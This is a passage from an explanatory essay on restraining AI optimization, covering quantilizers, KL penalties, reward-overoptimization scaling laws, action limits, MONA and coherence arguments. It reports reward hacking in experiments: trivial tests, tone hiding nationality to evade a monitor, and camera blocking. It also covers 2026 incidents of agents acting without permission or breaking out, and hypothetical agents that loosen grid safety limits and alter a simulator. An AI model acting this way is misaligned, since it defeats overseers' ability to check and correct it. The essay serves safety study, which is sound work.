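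*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) develops an algorithm for agents with several scores and explains in its discussion how it works with a single score. In each situation, the achievable totals range from what the worst policy would earn to what the best would earn, and the agent's aspiration is an interval within that range. For each possible action, the agent works out which totals would still be achievable afterwards, then moves the aspiration up or down to fit within them, shrinking it if necessary. With a single score, a small change to how the agent passes its aspiration on to the next step turns the agent into a quantilizer, but this change is not feasible with several scores.

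If the clinic's AI picks at random among the 17 rosters that score 7 or 8, it always schedules two or three hours of cleaning. But the aspiration applies to the average score, so an AI could also meet it by scheduling no cleaning on three days out of four and nothing but cleaning on the fourth, which averages 7.5 points. Designers therefore still need a rule for choosing among the policies that meet the aspiration, and that rule must not be to maximize something else. They also have to choose the range. With an aspiration of 9 to 10, a random choice among the qualifying rosters leaves out cleaning 52% of the time, as often as the satisficer with a threshold of 9.

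Bounded goals can fail to limit an agent's behavior because the agent keeps trying to make success more certain. Aspirations can protect against this. If the target range for the probability of success ends well below 100%, the agent has no reason to use resources on making success slightly more likely.

### How much pressure is safe

Developers of language models usually restrain optimization by penalizing KL divergence from the original model or by stopping training early. Marklund and colleagues interpret both as limits on how much the agent learns about its environment. They argue that a fully capable agent needs a prohibitive amount of information about people's wishes, but they also present a more hopeful theorem about restrained agents, which they call Goldilocks' law.

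The baseline P0 picks at random among the best *uninformed* policies, which know nothing about the environment or the designers' wishes, and V0 is their expected true reward. The agent then applies the penalized choice rule with optimization pressure λ. Marklund and colleagues prove that if the designers can convey any nonzero number of bits, some proxy within that limit and some positive λ give an expected true reward higher than V0. The theorem assumes finite numbers of policies and outcomes, and some chance that the best uninformed policies differ in how well they actually perform, since otherwise the agent would gain nothing by choosing among them.

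When λ rises from zero in the penalized rule, the average true reward initially changes at a rate equal to the covariance between the proxy and the true reward under the baseline. If policies with higher proxy rewards tend to have higher true rewards, this covariance is positive, so a small enough amount of optimization pressure raises the average true reward. Full maximization can still be disastrous because its result depends on the few policies with the highest proxy rewards.

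In the clinic example, suppose the true value is a + b, minus D points on any day without cleaning. Under the random baseline, the covariance is 7.22 − 0.556 · D, which is positive only if D is less than 13. If D is 20, even the lightest optimization of the proxy a + b does harm. With the staff baseline, the limit on D rises to 154.

The theorem therefore establishes that a good combination exists, but not how to find one. It guarantees that some proxy will work, which may not be the proxy the designers have. It doesn't specify λ or the size of the improvement, which may be negligible if the proxy conveys very few bits. Marklund and colleagues note that constraining an AI's capabilities also limits its potential value.

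### Measurements on language models

Designers who can't calculate the right amount of optimization pressure can try to measure it. The best-known attempt is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Its GPT-3 models are now obsolete, but later work has built on its method. A reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judges, and its scores served as the true reward. Gao and colleagues trained smaller proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels, then optimized a language model against each proxy.

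They measured the distance between the optimized model and the original as d, the square root of the KL divergence in natural units, or *nats* (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Setting the original model's true reward to zero, they found that these formulas fit the results:

Best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β · ln d)

In both, α controls the initial improvement and β the decline. For best-of-n, the true reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak comes at 6.25 nats, or the best of about 1,400 samples. Returning to zero would take 25 nats, or roughly 200 billion samples. For reinforcement learning, the peak comes at ln d = α/β − 1.

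Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), then tested it on n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). They report that the formulas predicted well. The reinforcement learning formula has infinite slope at d = 0, so they believe it does not hold very close to the original model.

The strength view concerns how far an agent optimizes, and one experiment separated this from the agent's size. Gao and colleagues optimized language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy. The larger model started out better and gained less, but the true reward of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and true reward at a given divergence was about the same. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, by contrast, larger models did worse on the true reward, although Gao and colleagues tested only two model sizes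 and the tasks were very different.

Gao and colleagues got less encouraging results with KL penalties. When they added a penalty to reinforcement learning, the true reward depended only on how far the model ended up from the original. The penalty made training settle at an earlier point on the same curve of true reward against distance, much as stopping early would. At a given distance, the penalty raised the proxy reward without measurably raising the true reward. They warned that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

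They also concluded that KL divergence shouldn't be used to compare methods, because reinforcement learning used far more of it than best-of-n sampling, both to improve the true reward and to damage it. A safe limit for one method may therefore be much too strict or too loose for another. The methods matched more closely when compared by proxy reward, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak true reward.

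Direct alignment algorithms, a newer group of training methods, adjust a language model from people's choices without training a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods when GPT-4's judgments replace the true reward, with a typical error half that of a quadratic curve. Correcting for the models' tendency to write longer answers did not prevent the decline. The decline therefore does not require an explicit scalar reward model, although the training data still consists of comparisons that such a model could represent.

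Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons improved the results but did not find a clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If the designers have M comparisons and allow a divergence of K nats, the gain in true reward grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

The idea behind the formula is a simplified model in which each possible response has a true reward drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the agent knows nothing about the rest. Even with perfect knowledge, it can do no better than pick the best of those 2M, and the best of m draws from a bell curve is at most about σ · √(2 · ln m) above average. The allowed divergence sets a similar limit of σ · √(2K). Aouad and colleagues prove that the gain cannot exceed

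σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. They also construct a set of comparisons and a proxy that come within a constant factor of the limit.

K should therefore grow in line with ln(pM). A smaller K wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks over-optimization. If p is 1 and there are 300,000 comparisons, the formula gives 13.3 nats. Ten times as much data raises this to 15.6 nats but raises the limit on the gain by only 8%. If p is one in a thousand, 300,000 comparisons support just 6.4 nats. The rule is hard to apply without an estimate of p, which Aouad and colleagues describe as a stylized measure of how well comparisons generalize across prompts.

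The tests of the formula used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges, with proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A 4-billion-parameter language model generated 600 responses to each of 1,000 real user prompts, and up to 300 pairs were compared for each prompt. The formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results and fit much better than alternatives in which the gain grows linearly with the amount of data or with its square root. It held for best-of-n sampling, for a method that reweights the original model's responses, and for noisy comparisons.

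These experiments measure ordinary quality, where a bad response is only somewhat worse than an average one. A bell curve of such scores doesn't include extreme failures like a day without cleaning. The experiments also use another model to judge every response, so they can't detect flaws that the judge shares with the proxy.

### Where a KL limit stops protecting

The derivation of the σ · √(2K) limit also gives a limit on losses. If true rewards under the baseline follow a bell curve, an agent that stays within K nats of the baseline can lose at most σ · √(2K) on average, whatever its proxy. A KL limit is therefore a safeguard when the worst plans are only moderately bad, but the guarantee fails if rare plans are far worse than a bell curve would predict.

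Suppose the baseline chooses a ruinous plan one time in a million, and the proxy mistakenly gives it an enormous score. An agent whose KL divergence from the baseline is limited to 1 nat can choose this plan about 9.5% of the time and follow the baseline otherwise. A quantilizer with q = 0.37 also diverges by at most 1 nat, but chooses the plan at most 2.7 times in a million. KL divergence is an average over the agent's choices, so a huge increase in the probability of one rare plan can add little to it. The quantilizer limits the increase for each plan separately. This is why the penalized rule in the clinic table skipped cleaning more often than the quantilizer at the same average score.

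Heavy-tailed errors make the problem worse. Suppose the chance that a baseline plan has a proxy score of about s falls as a power of s, such as 1/s³. An agent could choose such a plan with probability 1/√s and follow the baseline the rest of the time. This adds about √s to its average score, while its divergence from the baseline is at most about 3 · ln(s)/√s. As s grows, the average score rises without limit and the divergence falls towards zero. For a score of a million, the agent chooses such a plan one time in a thousand, gains about 1,000 points on average and diverges by about 0.03 nats.

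A penalty of any fixed size is then too weak, because the agent can always find a plan whose score outweighs it. If the high scores come from errors and the plans are otherwise ordinary, the agent gets an enormous proxy reward and people gain almost nothing. If the plans are harmful, people are worse off. With bell-curve errors, high scores are too rare for the agent to do this, so the penalty restrains it.

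Another difficulty is that designers have to learn real baselines from records. The penalized rule never chooses a plan that has zero probability under the baseline, but a learned baseline can give skipping cleaning some probability even if the staff never do it. If the records cover 1,000 days, all with cleaning, a standard estimate of the chance that the staff skip it tomorrow is 1 in 1,002. An agent could then skip cleaning every day at a divergence of 6.9 nats, which is less than Gao and colleagues reached with best-of-60,000 sampling.

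The estimate is higher where records are scarcer. After ten days of records from a new building, it would be 1 in 12, and the agent would incur a penalty of 2.5 nats for skipping cleaning there. A penalty towards a learned baseline is therefore weakest in unfamiliar situations, where people's past behavior is the least informative. An agent that can influence its circumstances would have a reason to seek out such situations, since the same penalty allows it more freedom there. A quantilizer with a learned baseline has the same weakness, because it caps an action's probability at a multiple of the probability the baseline assigns.

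## Limiting what an agent can search

Limiting how hard an agent optimizes makes it less likely to choose dangerous plans, but it can still consider them. Designers can instead restrict which plans the agent considers, or narrow the part of the world that its goal and planning cover. The agent can then search the remaining plans with no limit on how hard it optimizes.

### Reserved hours and a new option

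Suppose the clinic's manager reserves three of the ten hours for cleaning and lets the AI assign only the other seven. That leaves 36 of the 66 rosters, those with at least three hours of cleaning. The AI still maximizes a + b, which omits cleaning, and inspects every available roster. Its best score is now 7, and all eight rosters that reach it include exactly three hours of cleaning.

Measured by KL divergence from a random draw over all 66 rosters, this AI optimizes harder than the unrestricted maximizer, which never cleans. Its divergence is log2(66/8) = 3.0 bits, compared with 2.6 bits for the maximizer. A KL limit of 2.8 bits would therefore rule out this AI, which never causes a disaster, and allow the maximizer, which causes one every day.

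The reservation lowers the score by three points. Reserving a single hour would prevent a disaster just as well and lower the score by only one point. But if the staff decide how to use the reserved time, a larger reserve gives them more hours for cleaning or anything else the designers forgot, whereas adding cleaning to the objective protects only cleaning.

Now suppose a software update lets the AI call in up to five hours of staff time from the ward next door. The ward can spare four hours, but losing a fifth hour puts its patients at risk. Nobody foresaw this option, so no rule covers it. The AI takes all five hours because each one adds a point to its score.

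| What the AI can do | Plans | Best score | Bits of optimization | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assign all ten hours | 66 | 10 | 2.6 | No cleaning |
| Assign seven hours | 36 | 7 | 2.2 | Three hours of cleaning |
| Assign seven hours and take up to five from the ward | 371 | 12 | 4.8 | Three hours of cleaning, ward at risk |

The bits on each row measure the choice against a random draw from that row's plans. The last two rows have the same objective and method of choosing, so the new option alone accounts for the new harm. How hard the AI optimizes still matters once the option exists, because an AI that picked at random from the 371 plans would take the fifth hour 25% of the time, while the maximizer always takes it.

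### Limits on tasks, tools and time

One proposal is to give AI systems limited jobs. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* defines a task as a goal that an AI can satisfy as fully as possible by optimizing a bounded part of space, for a limited time and with limited effort. Making as many paperclips as possible doesn't qualify, because the goal covers every paperclip anywhere, now and in the future.

A goal can look like a limited task without being one. In Arbital's version of the sorcerer's apprentice story, an enchanted broomstick must have one cauldron at least 90% full by one o'clock, and its score cannot rise above 1. But like Bostrom's paperclip machine, the broomstick can never be completely sure that it has succeeded, so it keeps pouring until the workshop floods. The goal limits which cauldron must be filled and by when, but not how much water the broomstick can use.

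A satisficing broomstick could stop, but it might still flood the workshop or cause a disaster after one o'clock. Its internal processes would need limits too. A part of the system that tried to use memory as efficiently as possible would have an open-ended goal, even though the system as a whole had a modest one.

Designers can also restrict the agent's actions and tools. The clinic's office assistant program can't cancel the cleaning contract if it has no access to contracts. Such limits are strongest when designers list what the agent may do instead of what it may not do, because a new option then stays unavailable until somebody adds it. If the manager only bans taking hours from the ward next door, the AI can still take them from the laboratory.

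Even a short list of permitted actions can allow a huge number of plans. An assistant that can only send email could still ask an employee to cancel a contract. In *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) consider limits on actions a sensible precaution for a system that manages data center workloads. They doubt that such limits will work for general-purpose agents, because the real world usually offers very many ways to achieve a given result.

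Recent incidents show that limits on access can be missing or can fail. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes security tests in 2026 in which AI agents acted without permission against real people and organizations. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports similar incidents that year in tests by or for OpenAI and Anthropic. The agents couldn't have done this harm without reaching outside systems, but the incidents don't show that access caused them to misuse it. Three Anthropic models that reached real targets responded differently to signs that the targets were real, and only the newest decided to stop. The agents also gained access in different ways. The institute gave its agents internet access on purpose, a configuration error gave Anthropic's agents access, and OpenAI's agents broke out.

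The remaining proposal is to shorten the agent's planning horizon. An AI that optimizes only today's roster has no reason to use today's hours to gain control of next month's budget. But it also has no reason to avoid harm that arrives tomorrow, so it will schedule overtime that leaves the staff exhausted the next day whenever that raises today's score.

### Short horizons with far-sighted approval

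Farquhar and colleagues designed their method, *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval* (MONA), to keep the benefits of a short horizon without losing foresight. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favors the action that makes the current reward plus all expected later rewards as large as possible:

r(s1, a1) + γ · r(s2, a2) + γ² · r(s3, a3) + …

Here s1 and a1 are the present state and action, and γ is the discount factor. MONA drops the later terms and adds an approval score:

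r(s1, a1) + approval(s1, a1)

The approval score is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the job. The agent can still learn to take steps whose benefits come much later, but only if the overseer can see in advance why they are useful.

The method targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns an undeserved reward through two or more steps, none of which would be enough alone. Farquhar and colleagues tested it in three environments. Two used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model since replaced by newer ones, and the third was a simple grid.

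In the first experiment, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. It earned reward for writing valid and correct tests, but nobody checked whether the tests covered the whole problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests so simple that almost any program would pass. Its reward was high, but its programs did badly on separate, thorough tests. With MONA, the model earned less reward in training but wrote better programs.

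In the second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten version. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in its tone. It described the same finances more negatively for an English teacher than for a Welsh one, then used the difference to make its decision. The MONA model scored about as well as is possible without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality on an application did not affect its decisions.

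In the third experiment, an agent on a grid had to push one box into a hole monitored by a camera. The episode ended when the camera detected a box going in, so an agent that blocked the camera's view with one box could push in both and score twice. The researchers could gradually vary the agent's horizon, meaning how many steps ahead it planned. When the approval scores were accurate, an agent that planned only one step ahead behaved as intended, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. When the researchers added noise to the approval scores, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the job well, but at some horizons it still did so without blocking the camera.

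In the two language model environments, both training methods used the same rewards, each a single number. The difference in behavior must therefore come from how far ahead training optimized, which is good evidence for the strength view, and specifically for reach. The experiments are weaker evidence of how common such hacking would be elsewhere, because the researchers designed each environment to contain a loophole. They also told the model in the programming environment that it was a bad programmer, so that training would have something to improve.

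The loan experiment also shows how easily the protection can disappear. One version based the approval score on the loan decision made by a separate, fixed copy of the model. The model learned to write summaries whose tone influenced that copy, and hacking returned. Approval therefore has to depend on whether a plan looks good to the overseer beforehand. If the overseer runs the plan and scores the result, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning again.

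MONA can outperform imitation. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval score is the future reward an expert would earn after the agent's action, perfectly optimizing the MONA objective earns at least as much as the expert in every state. They could not prove that a shorter horizon always prevents long-range hacking, because an agent with a short horizon might take the first step of a hack for other reasons. A longer horizon also doesn't always bring more reward. In one of their examples, planning one step ahead earns 91 points and planning two steps ahead loses 91.

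The method also does not prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming environment, for example, the model could write a program that recognizes each test and returns the stored answer. Designers therefore have to choose steps small enough for an overseer to judge, which might mean tiny steps for a very capable agent. The agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about each step.

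Few follow-ups appear to have been published. Heath's *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) returned to the grid environment. In DeepMind's released data for trained neural networks, agents hacked in 91.5% of cases under ordinary reinforcement learning and in none under MONA with perfect approval scores. Heath replaced the perfect scores with a learned estimate, because real overseers make mistakes. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it did the job as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with perfect approval.

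This result is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. The training runs had at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most settings had only one run. As Heath acknowledges, an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to hack. Longer training might bring back the agent's ability, its hacking or both.

### Searching for the highest-rated plan

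Some AI safety researchers argue that an agent searching for the plan its evaluator rates highest will find the evaluator's mistakes. Suppose the clinic's AI submits each roster with a written justification, and the manager scores the proposal. If the AI considers only a few ordinary proposals, the one with the highest score is probably good. But if it searches every possible text, some will score higher than any honest proposal by misleading or pressuring the manager. The harder and wider the AI searches, the more likely it is to choose one of these texts.

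This is worse than the ordinary scoring error in Goodhart's law, because the plans can influence the evaluator. Replacing the manager with a program only changes which mistakes the search can exploit. A simpler goal doesn't help much either. If the manager had to judge only whether one floor was clean, a misleading report could still earn full marks. Proponents of the argument infer that the difficulty comes from this kind of search and not from the complexity of human values. Adding a second check to reject suspicious plans doesn't solve the problem, because the search will then favor plans that fool both checks.

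If they are right, changing the objective format would not be enough, because an agent could mislead an evaluator who gives three scores just as it could mislead one who gives a single score. The proposed remedy is an agent that evaluates its options without making a good evaluation its goal. For example, a nurse who wants the ward to be clean thinks of a few plans, predicts what each would do and picks one. A plan to fool the inspector doesn't appeal to her, because she predicts that the ward would stay dirty. A nurse who cares only about the inspector's rating would have good reason to look for such a plan.

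The argument is about what a finished agent aims at, so it doesn't rule out using ratings during training. An agent that learned from ratings might come to care about clean wards or about the ratings themselves. The two kinds of agent would behave alike until the second was skilled enough to fool its raters, so designers could easily mistake one for the other. This is a serious practical objection, since nobody has a reliable way to produce the first kind and confirm that they have succeeded.

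Another objection is that the first nurse's predictions also contain errors, which a search through millions of plans would amplify. Proponents accept that the problem comes in degrees, but reply that someone who considers a handful of ordinary plans will make only small mistakes of this kind. That protection depends on searching narrowly, and it may weaken as an agent becomes more capable. Considering one more plan always looks worthwhile, since the agent can ignore it if it scores badly.

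The claim that every evaluator has exploitable errors also depends on what a plan may contain. When the AI can submit only three whole numbers that add up to 10, no roster can deceive the manager about its contents. The manager might still forget about cleaning, but the AI can't write text that encourages the mistake. Limiting the search space therefore addresses the argument directly, but it also prevents the AI from explaining anything useful.

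### What restrictions cost

The strongest argument against restricting what an AI can search is that the most valuable plans may be ones nobody has thought of. Marklund and colleagues observe that designers could reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. A method that only permits plans people already understand gives up much of that benefit. Farquhar and colleagues make the same point with "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first took it for a blunder and later recognized it as brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to find such a move, because no overseer would have approved of it in advance.

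Go has a perfectly specified objective, so a baffling move that wins is a good move. When the objective is a flawed proxy, people may be unable to tell whether a baffling plan with a high score is brilliant or exploits an error. Farquhar and colleagues therefore see a trade-off between new ideas and evidence of safety. In 2025, they advised against using MONA on current systems because they thought developers could still detect and correct those systems' mistakes.

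Restrictions based on a list of dangers have the opposite weakness, because they leave the agent free to use any plan nobody listed. Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software and earns reward for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages occur because protective equipment shuts down when a sensor reading crosses a limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then alters the simulator so the software still passes. The designers could forbid both actions once they knew about them, but there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

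One argument for restricting agents is that many useful jobs don't require unlimited options. Stockfish is limited to legal chess moves and plays far better than any person. An AI that writes code on request loses little if its objective covers only the quality of that code. Companies also have commercial reasons to prefer restricted systems, since a malfunctioning agent with access to everything could destroy a customer's records even without dangerous goals.

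Restrictions on actions need not make an agent much less effective, either. If a trading program maximizes profit by any means, designers could train a second program to copy its legal trades and make no trade in place of its illegal ones. The second program would give up only the profit from illegal trades. Its objective could still be scalar, scoring 1 for each correct choice and 0 for any other, so the restriction doesn't require several goals.

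The trading example assumes that designers can recognize an illegal trade during training, although courts may take years to decide whether a trade was legal, while its profit appears the same day. It also assumes that the first program is safe to build and run, which is doubtful if that program is powerful enough to cause serious harm before anyone can copy it. Training two systems costs more than training one, and a company racing its competitors may decide not to pay the extra cost.

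Some of the trade-off disappears when an agent can search widely for ideas but has few ways to act on them. An AI that looks for cancer drugs could consider billions of molecules but be allowed only to send a short list to a laboratory. The list might still contain a molecule with an effect that the laboratory would miss, so the arrangement depends on how well people can test the molecules. It is also unsuitable for jobs that depend on acting quickly, such as balancing an electricity grid from second to second.

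## Whether strength and format can be told apart

In the clinic comparisons, restraint means optimizing the same objective, a + b, less strongly. A critic can reply that restraint changes the objective, because an agent that optimizes one score mildly is also optimizing some other score fully. The strength view and the format view may therefore be two descriptions of the same behavior.

### Restraint as a different objective

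The KL penalty gives the simplest case. The penalized AI makes its average score minus a penalty as large as possible. Both parts are averages over the AI's own choice probabilities, so they combine into one sum:

Σ P(x) · [s(x) − (1/λ) · ln(P(x)/P0(x))]

The expression in square brackets is a score for plan x, so an AI that optimizes a + b under a penalty is maximizing this modified score without restraint.

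At the clinic, with a random baseline and λ = 1, the AI chooses each no-cleaning roster 4.0 times as often as the baseline does, giving each a modified score of 10 − ln 4.0 = 8.6. It chooses each roster with one hour of cleaning 1.47 times as often as the baseline does, giving each a score of 9 − ln 1.47 = 8.6. All 66 rosters have the same modified score because the AI shifts probability between them until no further shift helps.

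Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022) prove in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* that a penalized agent does exactly what it would do in a game against an imagined adversary. The adversary changes the scores to hurt the agent but must stay within limits set by the baseline and λ, and it can take more points from plans that the baseline rarely chooses. Whatever permitted changes the adversary makes, the agent's average score is at least the penalized total, which is 8.6 at the clinic. The AI skips cleaning on 67% of days, and the guarantee doesn't cover a disaster that takes away 100 points on each of those days, because that loss is far outside the limits.

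Arbital describes the quantilizer in a similar way, as a maximizer facing an adversary that can make some outcomes arbitrarily bad. Suppose the adversary can spread harm over the plans however it likes, as long as the baseline's expected harm is k. It will put all the harm on the plan whose probability the AI has raised most, so the AI should maximize

average score − k · (largest value of P(x)/P0(x))

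This is good evidence for the critic. An AI that prepares for the worst of many possible scores has a plural objective, combined by a form of maximin. But those scores come from the baseline, not from goals anyone wrote down, and some of them count cleaning even if no designer thought of it.

A satisficer also fits the pattern, because it maximizes a yes-or-no score for whether a plan is good enough. If it accepts any roster with a + b of at least 9, it maximizes a score that is 1 for those 21 rosters and 0 for the rest. The score must be based on the AI's forecast rather than the result. Scoring the result would make the AI maximize its chance of success, as the clinic's AI did when it gave up cleaning.

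The critic is largely right here. "Satisfice on a + b" and "maximize a yes-or-no score for the forecast" pick out the same 21 rosters, and under either description the tie-breaking rule determines whether the clinic gets cleaned.

### Any behavior maximizes something

The objection can go further, because any behavior fits some utility function. This matters for coherence arguments, which aim to show that an agent loses out by its own standards unless its choices fit a utility function. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a decision theory textbook, gives the usual example. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and starts with juice. They will pay a penny to swap it for coffee, another to swap the coffee for tea, and a third to get the juice back. A person who foresees all three trades would stop early, but the textbook constructs a different series of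 offers that costs even this person a penny.

Some AI safety researchers have inferred that a system much smarter than people will look like a maximizer of expected utility, and will therefore be dangerous. Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, accepts that such a system may look like a maximizer but denies that danger follows. Any policy perfectly maximizes a utility function that equals 1 whenever the agent does what that policy would do, given everything that has happened so far, and 0 otherwise. For example, a robot that twitches on the floor perfectly maximizes a function that rewards twitching in exactly that way.

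Any agent's behavior fits some scalar objective. If fitting one counts as maximizing, then every quantilizer, satisficer and thermostat is a maximizer. The strength view can't be about maximizing in this sense, because it doesn't separate dangerous systems from harmless ones. The format view has the same problem, because a scalar objective fits even an agent whose designers gave it several goals.

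Limiting what an objective may refer to makes both views testable again. Shah's function depends on the whole history of the world and on the agent's own actions. If utility may depend only on the state of the world, many behaviors fit no utility function except one that is indifferent to everything.

Another reply, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but argues that it misses a connection, because a system's behavior will seem goal-directed when modeling it as a maximizer is useful and not merely possible. Writing down Shah's function for the clinic's AI would require listing its choice in every possible situation, while "it maximizes a + b" is a single line and predicts what the AI will do if the working day grows to 12 hours.

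Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that a system can look consistent to an observer without being consistent internally. In her example, an assistant program agrees to a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades to $7 to add morning classes, then takes $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. It ends up paying $6 for what it could have had for $5. An observer can always explain these choices as a preference for that exact series of deals. But if the program really wants only gym access and money, it has a reason to change.

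Grace guesses that such changes usually make a system pursue goals more forcefully, because a system that works for a goal one day and against it the next wastes effort. She doesn't claim to know how strong this pressure is, and notes that it has not made humans consistent in hundreds of thousands of years. She argues convincingly that the process producing the choices is what matters, but her argument is weak evidence that advanced AI will become a maximizer. Training may be a stronger pressure, since developers who reward long-term results favor systems that achieve them.

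### What the modified score refers to

The score created by a KL penalty is less empty than Shah's function, because it is short and makes predictions. But it depends on how likely the AI is to choose an option, as well as on the outcome. When the penalized AI spreads its choices, a particular no-cleaning roster gets 8.6. If the AI chose that roster every day, its probability would be 66 times what it is under the baseline, and its modified score would be 10 − ln 66 = 5.8, even though the patients, the calls and the dirt would be the same.

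No fixed score for rosters can make one particular mixture of several rosters better than every alternative. The average of several fixed numbers is never higher than the highest of them, so a mixture of rosters can be optimal only if they all tie, and then any other mixture of them is just as good. If the designers froze the modified scores at 8.6 and told an AI to maximize them, it could clean all day or never clean and get the maximum score either way.

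People sometimes also care about how a choice is made. In the textbook's example, which it credits to Mark Machina, a mother with one treat and two children would rather toss a coin than give the treat directly to either child. No utilities for "Abbie gets the treat" and "Ben gets the treat" can explain this, since the coin toss is worth the average of the two and so can't be better than both. The textbook advises checking whether the outcomes include everything that matters to the person. If "gets the treat fairly" is a separate outcome, the mother's choice can maximize expected utility.

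This is a good answer for the mother, because she values fairness. It is less natural for the clinic, where picking a roster often harms nobody. The designers add the penalty because they don't trust a + b. They may still call it part of the objective, so it is more useful to ask whether the two descriptions ever predict different behavior.

### When the descriptions make different predictions

A single record of choices cannot separate strength from format. Suppose two AIs follow the penalized rule with λ = 1. One scores rosters by a + b, and its baseline imitates the staff, who skip cleaning one day in a hundred. The other uses the same score but loses 2.99 points on any day without cleaning, and its baseline is random. Both choose each roster with the same probability and skip cleaning on 9.2% of days, although the first protects cleaning through restraint toward its baseline and the second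 through an objective that covers cleaning.

Now the designers loosen the penalty by raising λ.

| λ | No cleaning: staff baseline, score a + b | No cleaning: random baseline, 2.99 points lost without cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| 2 | 26.5% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 89.1% | 0.005% |

The restrained AI gives up cleaning as the restraint loosens, while the AI with better coverage cleans more reliably, because skipping an hour of cleaning gains it one point and loses it 2.99. Designers who can vary the pressure can therefore tell the two apart, though they could not do so by watching only at λ = 1, however long they watched.

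More computing power has a similar effect. An AI that has enough computing power for only six random draws and keeps the best skips cleaning on 66.5% of days, while one that fully maximizes the modified score with λ = 1 skips it on 66.7%. With ten times the computing power, the first AI keeps the best of 60 draws and almost never cleans, while the second still skips cleaning on 66.7% of days. Limited ability and a built-in penalty can both make an AI's behavior look mild, but only the penalty's effect remains as the system improves.

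Another test is to add options. If a software update adds 66 useless plans that score zero, the random baseline picks evenly among 132 plans. A maximizer of a + b ignores the new plans. The quantilizer with q = 1/3 now keeps 44 plans instead of 22, and 11 of them are the rosters without cleaning, so it skips cleaning 25% of the time instead of 50%. A fixed score for each plan can't explain why adding worthless plans changes this rate. An objective can fit both cases only if it includes the baseline.

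We can test whether a system searches at all by giving it valuable new options, as with the table of checkers moves. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) gives a similar example of a system of if-then rules that reliably tidies a house but is unlikely to find strange new ways of doing it. Its past behavior could fit the same objective as the behavior of a program that searches.

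The descriptions also differ when an agent can build a successor. Take the penalized AI with λ = 1, which earns 8.6 points a day after the penalty, and suppose the baseline would hand the rosters to a maximizer one time in 10,000. Handing them over for certain incurs a single penalty of ln 10,000 = 9.2 points. If the penalty doesn't apply to the successor's choices, the AI gets 10 points a day and within a week has a higher total than if it had kept the job. If the penalty does apply, the successor's rosters earn 10 − ln 6 = 8.2 points a day, so the AI scores higher by keeping the job.

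An AI that fully maximizes a score with a penalty added will exploit any gap in how the designers wrote the penalty. Arbital calls for a definition of mild optimization that treats a successor's optimization as part of its builder's, even if building the successor took little effort. Writing restraint into the objective still leaves open how hard the agent optimizes that objective.

Systems that behave identically now can also behave differently later. Grace compares two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is enjoying the rest, and the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The second couple will probably settle their argument and drive off.

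Some differences never show up in behavior. *Policy Alignment* notes that an agent's probabilities and utilities can be mixed into each other without changing any of its decisions, including those in hypothetical situations. An AI that skips cleaning may think infections almost never happen or may care very little about them, and its choices can be the same either way. Likewise, doubling the scale of a score is equivalent to doubling λ. Designers who set λ know its value, but an outside observer of a trained model may have to look inside the model.

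### Strength and format together

Strength and format can therefore be told apart if objectives refer only to outcomes or plans and the designers state the baseline separately. The clinic can then test both factors at once. The table gives the chance of a day with no cleaning when the objective omits cleaning and ties are broken at random. Under the random baseline, 16.7% of days have no cleaning.

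| Objective | Full maximization | Quantilizer, q = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 100% | 50% |
| Maximin, min(a, b) | 100% | 27.6% |
| Threshold, three hours each | 33.3% | 26.5% |

The quantilizer needs only a ranking of rosters, so it can keep 22 rosters under every format. This gives the format test the common limit it required.

Maximin ranks the 15 rosters that meet the threshold first, and five of these have no cleaning. The other seven of the 22 places go to rosters whose smaller number is two. Two of the 13 such rosters have no cleaning, so they add 7 · 2/13 = 1.08 more on average. The chance of no cleaning is (5 + 1.08)/22 = 27.6%.

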